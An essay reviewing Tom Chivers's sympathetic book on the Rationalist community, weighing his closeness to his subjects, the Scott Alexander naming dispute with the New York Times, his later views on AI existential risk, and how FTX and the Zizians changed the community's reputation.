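While the book was still a plan, Chivers's literary agency promised an in-depth look, in the style of the journalist Jon Ronson, at "a very strange and occasionally sinister internet subculture". The finished book is more sympathetic. In it, Chivers writes that the Rationalists might "just plausibly" deserve the credit if a friendly superintelligence one day takes humanity to the stars.

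Chivers was already fond of the Rationalists when he began the book, so he was not a reporter who set out to expose them and was won over. He told Clearer Thinking that around the time of the AlphaGo match in 2016, before anyone had suggested a book, he was at "peak obsession" with the back catalogue of Slate Star Codex. An agency's description of the book uses the word "sinister", but agencies write such descriptions to sell books. His liking for the Rationalists helped him understand them, but it may also have made him too easy on them.

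### Getting in

Paul Crowley, a Google engineer who had emailed Chivers about his Bostrom review, became his guide. Others were more careful. Chivers said in a later interview that Scott Alexander has a reputation as the nicest man in the world but was stand-offish with him, and that he never got an "all-access pass". Yudkowsky refused to be interviewed but answered technical questions. Aaronson writes in *Book review* that he did so over Skype, but Chivers, who asked the questions, told Clearer Thinking it was by email.

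In one of those emails, Yudkowsky wrote that most people aren't clever enough to apply utilitarianism case by case and should follow rules instead. Chivers thought Yudkowsky was including him in "most people".

The meetings were awkward too. In Berkeley, people ordered pizza and went straight to discussing AI risk or whether we live in a simulation, and Chivers's jokes fell flat. People at a London meetup spent about an hour of the ninety minutes agreeing on rules for who could speak. When Katja Grace asked Chivers why he was writing the book, he gave two contradictory answers, and she asked which one he meant. He seems to have described the Rationalists' manner well. In *Discussion thread The AI Does Not Hate You by Tom Chivers*, a page on LessWrong, one reader reports reading his sentence about Rationalists and small talk aloud at the office, where everyone thought it fitted.

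The suspicion Chivers met surprised him and hurt him a little. While he was doing his interviews, he introduced himself on a forum for readers of Slate Star Codex, and one member offered to bet that anything he published would be "hugely negative". Scott Alexander, the blog's author, took the other side for $1,000, to go to a charity of the winner's choice. Alexander won, as Chivers recalled in an UnHerd article in June 2020.

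Chivers found Alexander's support touching and flattering. It also put him in an odd position for a journalist, since one of his main subjects now stood to lose money and some reputation if Chivers was unkind. The pressure was probably slight, but it was all toward kindness, because nobody had offered a bet that the book would be too soft.

### The charges against the community

Part 7 of the book, "Dark Sides", covers the accusations in four chapters and 30 pages. The fullest description of it available for free is by a commenter on the LessWrong page who had some responsibility for the site's reputation. Chivers asks whether the Rationalists are a cult and, after a discussion the commenter considered sensible, decides that they aren't.

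Another chapter is called "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth". Critics often explain the worry about AI by the kind of people who have it: they are frightened of death, say, or have read too much science fiction. One can work out what such an explanation would prove with Bayes' theorem, which Chivers covers in Part 3. Let $R$ be the claim that AI is a serious risk and $B$ the fact that the Rationalists believe it. Then

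$$\frac{P(R \mid B)}{P(\text{not } R \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid R)}{P(B \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}$$

If the Rationalists' fears would have led them to believe in the risk whether or not it was real, then learning that they believe in it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of it. Someone who gave the risk a 5% chance before hearing of the Rationalists should still give it 5%. So the critics may succeed in showing that the Rationalists' belief is worthless as evidence, but this doesn't make the risk any smaller.

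Poole made a similar point in The Spectator. He wondered whether the Rationalists were a millenarian movement or, as one sceptic in the book calls them, a "sex cult", but said we might need to take them seriously even if they were. He joked that Stuart Russell was "not among the cultists".

Motives do matter when a reader has to rely on somebody's judgement. A lay reader can check the arithmetic of Mickey's broom but not whether an AI could go from below human ability to far above it in days, and so has good reason to ask who thinks it could and why.

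The chapter on feminism is six pages long, and the chapter on the neoreactionaries, far-right thinkers who want to replace democracy with rule by kings, is five. Chivers attributes the neoreactionaries' presence among the Rationalists to the Rationalists' willingness to discuss any idea politely, which attracts people whom nobody else will talk to. According to the same commenter, both chapters give roughly the defence Scott Alexander would have given. The commenter meant this as praise, but it is one of the more worrying comments on the book's independence.

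The extract on feminism that Aaronson reprints shows this. In 2014 Aaronson wrote a long blog comment saying that, as a young man, he had been so terrified of seeming like a sexual predator that he thought constantly of suicide. Chivers calls it "a thoughtful and rather sweet remark". He says some feminist bloggers "weirdly" picked it up, quotes an especially scornful one, and moves on to Alexander's 10,000-word defence of his friend Aaronson. Chivers then explains Alexander's view that society can make both many women in science and shy male nerds miserable, in different ways.

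That is a reasonable view, and the scornful blogger had been cruel. But in this passage, readers get Aaronson's feelings in detail and Alexander's argument at its best, and only an insult from the other side. Chivers worked hard to state the Rationalists' case in a form they would accept, and he could have taken some of the same care with the feminists' case.

### The exercise with Anna Salamon

The passage reviewers praised most, in which Chivers finds himself crying, also shows how close he came to his subjects. In it, Anna Salamon, the head of the Center for Applied Rationality, takes him through an exercise called internal double crux. The name comes from a method for settling arguments between two people, who look for a crux, a belief that would change someone's mind if it turned out to be false. Chivers gave Clearer Thinking the example of school uniforms. Someone who favours them only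 because they think uniforms reduce bullying should stop favouring them if shown that they don't. In the internal version, one person takes both sides.

McCluskey's *Book review* quotes Chivers's warning that the exercise sounds "a bit mystical and self-helpy", which he then denies.

Chivers was honest to include the scene near the end of the book in which Salamon guides him through the exercise, because readers can see how he reached his view and discount it if they like. But he could only learn from the exercise how he felt. A parent who spent an hour imagining a comet strike might well cry too, and that wouldn't make the strike more likely. Salamon was also one of the people he was writing about. In a later interview, he named two people whose disagreement makes him think first that he is probably wrong. They were Salamon and Crowley, whose remark about the children opens the book.

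### Is he a closet Rationalist?

Aaronson makes the best case for trusting Chivers. As far as Aaronson knew, the book was nearly the only study of the Rationalists by an outsider that judged their ideas on a scale from true to false instead of from quirky to offensive. He thinks Chivers's training in philosophy helped, since neither cold manners nor thought experiments about torture put him off. He also says that Chivers constantly challenges the people he meets, often with objections that would refute their worldview if correct.

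Leslie made an exception for Chivers in a series for which he normally interviews academics or expert practitioners. He thought Chivers had become an expert by writing the book, was a superb explainer, and was "very sane and not nutty".

Neither Aaronson nor Leslie is an entirely independent witness. Chivers defends Aaronson in the book, and Aaronson admits that he grew closer to the community partly because he learned in the 2014 row who his friends were. A commenter under his review replied that this is a good reason to join a social club but a poor one to join an intellectual movement. Leslie is a sympathetic colleague, and Chivers named him among the first when effective altruists asked in 2021 which journalists to follow.

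McCluskey, who describes Chivers as a "quasi-outsider", wished that Chivers and Yudkowsky could write a book together and called this one a close substitute. That is very high praise for how accurately Chivers explains the ideas. It's less reassuring about his portrait of the community, because Yudkowsky couldn't be expected to write impartially about his own followers.

Aaronson predicted that the main criticism of the book would be that Chivers understood the Rationalists so well, and endorsed so much of what they think, that he must be a "closet rationalist" himself. Aaronson quoted no critic who had said so, and hardly anyone seems to have said it since. Tom H., the Goodreads reader, came closest when he called the book half a fan letter. Mak complained about the digressions, and Poole's question about a cult concerned the Rationalists rather than Chivers.

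This is weaker evidence of the book's fairness than it might seem. Chivers guesses that the publisher changed the title partly because sales "weren't great", and people who dislike the Rationalists had little reason to buy a book about them. Friends of the community were much more likely to read it closely and write about it.

Chivers is open about his sympathy for the rationalists, so "closet" is the wrong word for him. He told Clearer Thinking that he is "rationalist fond" and "rationalist sympathetic", but not a Rationalist, because he spends most of his life outside the community. He sees himself as a translator who takes its good ideas to people who would otherwise misunderstand them. He also said that writing the book had changed how he argues, what he writes about and who his friends are, and that the community had partly welcomed him in because he hadn't written a hatchet job.

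### Which way the mistakes lean

If sympathy had distorted the book, its mistakes should mostly flatter the Rationalists. Reviewers and readers have found these:

| Mistake or gap | Who noticed it | Effect on the Rationalists' image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls the University of California, Berkeley "UCLA Berkeley" | A LessWrong reader | None |
| Places an unkind comment thread on LessWrong that was really on Slate Star Codex | A LessWrong reader | Makes LessWrong look worse |
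| Leaves out the relaunch of LessWrong, announced in June 2017 | A LessWrong reader | Makes the community look as if it is fading |
| Calls the Rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians" | McCluskey | Makes their ethics look more extreme |
| Barely explains why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one | McCluskey | Hides a disputed step in their argument |
| Uses weak sceptics, or objections the Rationalists had already answered | Gavin and Tom H. | Makes their argument look stronger |

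The first four are errors or gaps in reporting that don't make anyone look better. The last two are choices about what to include, and both help the Rationalists' case. Together with the chapter on feminism, these choices suggest that Chivers reported accurately on the community but gave its opponents less space than they deserved.

Insiders did most of the checking, though, and people notice slights against themselves much more readily than undeserved praise. An expert on the community who was hostile to it might have found different mistakes.

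Sympathy may also have led Chivers to scrutinize the people themselves less closely. Wood, who liked the book, called it "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical". But Chivers doesn't go easy on everyone he writes about. He told the effective altruists that when he writes about charities that promote quack treatments for autism, he fully intends to damage those charities. He is gentle with the Rationalists because he looked at them and decided they deserved it, so his gentleness is justified only if that judgement was sound.

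### The row over Scott Alexander's name

A year after the book came out, Chivers took the Rationalists' side in a dispute with the *New York Times*. The paper's technology reporter Cade Metz was researching an article about Slate Star Codex. Chivers spoke to him on the record and encouraged others to talk to him, because he believed the piece would be broadly positive. Metz then told Alexander that the article would have to include his real name. Alexander, a practising psychiatrist, thought this would endanger his relations with patients, and took the blog down.

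In UnHerd, Chivers called the closure a disaster and declared an interest as "a huge fan". He said a hatchet job on the Rationalists would be incredibly easy, because a reporter could present a few appalling remarks from thousands of comments as typical. He described people harassing Alexander, including one who rang his clinic pretending to be a patient and tried to get him sacked. He also admitted that he had once worked out Alexander's real name, which he called mildly creepy. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, Aaronson called the article excellent and recommended it to his readers.

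The *Times* published its piece in February 2021, and Alexander called it negative and gave his side in *Statement on New York Times Article*. Chivers (2021) declined to say whether it was a hit job but thought it came "perilously close to outright misrepresentation". His example is a sentence in which Metz writes that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and then says Murray proposed a link between race and IQ. According to Chivers, Alexander had agreed with Murray only that poverty has a genetic component, in a post that doesn't mention race.

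If that is how the post reads, Chivers is right about the sentence. He is less convincing on the larger accusation, that the blog leads some readers towards the far right. He cites a 2019 survey in which readers who called themselves liberals or social democrats outnumbered conservatives by eight to one. But an overall ratio can't show whether a small minority is moving to the extremes, as the critics feared. To answer them, one would have to follow the same readers over time and count how many changed their views and in which direction.

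Chivers admits, nervously, that Alexander persuaded him that discrimination alone can't explain why there are so few women in technology and, in the other political direction, that trigger warnings are a good idea. Chivers thinks this gift for persuasion is why people on the left see the Rationalists as traitors. He accepts that radicalisation may be a problem, but doesn't think it is the real reason people consider Rationalist writers dangerous.

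This theory of the critics' motives is close to the kind of argument Chivers objects to in his own chapter title. Some critics may well resent a persuasive opponent and still be right about the views his readers come to hold. Both articles also omit one critic's accusation, made in the week the blog closed, that Alexander's followers were harassing the reporter and his editor.

Chivers had told the Rationalists that Metz was acting in good faith, and the outcome embarrassed him. A month later, effective altruists asked him what mistakes they had made with the press. He was reluctant to advise them after getting the affair "so badly wrong", but he suggested that they find some personable, media-savvy spokespeople. He was by then helping the people he had once reported on to deal with other reporters.

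### His views on AI since 2019

Chivers doesn't seem to have moved towards the Rationalists' most alarming forecasts, despite his closeness to them. In an interview before the *Times* piece appeared, he said it was debatable whether superintelligent AI was a serious problem, but that he found it plausible. In January 2022 he told Clearer Thinking that AGI might be harmless for some unforeseen reason, or might just need some clever people to fix it.

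He sounded more worried in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT. He agreed with Leslie that AI was a bigger existential threat than climate change, because an AI could hunt down the survivors. Asked for the range of expert opinion, he put Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI progress, at one end with 1%, Scott Alexander at 33%, and Yudkowsky at the far end, announcing that we have already lost. Many of the people he takes seriously, he said, think the chance of disaster is at least that of rolling double ones:

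$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{36} \approx 2.8\%$$

He also reported that AI researchers see a similar or greater chance of everything going marvellously. He was more careful with the surveys than in 2019, warning that some respondents may have counted other bad outcomes along with existential catastrophe.

Chivers's disagreement with Yudkowsky about the level of risk is good evidence that he doesn't simply repeat what the Rationalists tell him. Yudkowsky became close to certain of doom, while Chivers still saw the risk as fairly unlikely but too large to ignore. Chivers says he "really likes" MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but gives his own money to health charities. He also advised effective altruists not to recommend MIRI to newcomers, who might find it too strange.

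### What happened to the Rationalists' reputation

The Rationalists' public image has become much worse since Chivers wrote about them. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been the best-known donor in effective altruism, which overlaps heavily with the Rationalists. After that, killings were linked to the Zizians, a small group around an activist known as Ziz.

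Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, writes that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired both Ziz, whose "extremist rationalist cult" faces accusations over a string of murders and suicides, and Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm. That link is weak by itself, since a very popular story will have some terrible people among its readers. The Zizians are a more serious problem for Chivers's verdict on whether the community is a cult. He was judging the community as a whole, years before the killings, and a violent splinter group doesn't prove him wrong about the rest. But anyone judging it now would have to explain how such a group came out of a movement devoted to better reasoning.

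Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, goes much further. He calls the Rationalist subculture and its offshoots "an often racist cult", and offers little support for either word beyond saying that Yudkowsky's acquaintances are known for cult-like behaviour and race science. He traces Yudkowsky's fear of AI to a fear of death, and quotes what Yudkowsky wrote after his brother died at 19. Watkins then admits, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all". Readers learn much about why Yudkowsky might want to believe in an apocalypse but almost nothing about whether one is coming, which is what Chivers's chapter title warns against.

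Watkins has a stronger argument about FTX. He says Bankman-Fried could justify fraud because, by the Rationalists' reasoning, more money would let him do more good for the future. In January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed, Chivers had praised the Rationalists for following a chain of reasoning to its end when other people would stop because it had become too weird. He was thinking of AI, and accepted that they would often be wrong. But the same habit can also lead a person to commit a crime, and a writer less charmed by the habit might have spent longer on that danger.

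However, Yudkowsky had given Chivers the standard answer to this in his email about following rules. Someone who followed that advice would not have taken his customers' money, however much good he thought he could do with it. So it is unfair to present the fraud as something Yudkowsky taught.

Effective altruists and Rationalists are also different groups, and one Goodreads reviewer had complained that Chivers didn't make this clear. In 2021 Chivers told the effective altruists that he tends to think of the two groups as "the same people". Conflating them did the Rationalists no harm at the time, but since the fraud at FTX, one of the largest in recent history, it has made them share the blame.

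Chivers's book is no longer the only one about his subjects, and readers who want a hostile account can now find one easily. One example is Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, reviewed in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025). Becker's book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for immortality, and its subtitle includes the phrase "Silicon Valley's Crusade to Control the Fate of Humanity".

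Events have supported Chivers on one point: he credited the Rationalists with making AI a mainstream concern. When he wrote, "mainstream" meant that "sensible, grown-up people" were discussing it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered in September 2026 that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread widely. Lawmakers and investors were asking why companies were racing to build something their own staff thought could kill everyone.

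Ball reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. When Chivers imagines people thanking Yudkowsky and Bostrom for saving the world, he counts only their warnings. If AI does go badly wrong, the Rationalists who gave those warnings will also have helped to start two of the companies that built it.
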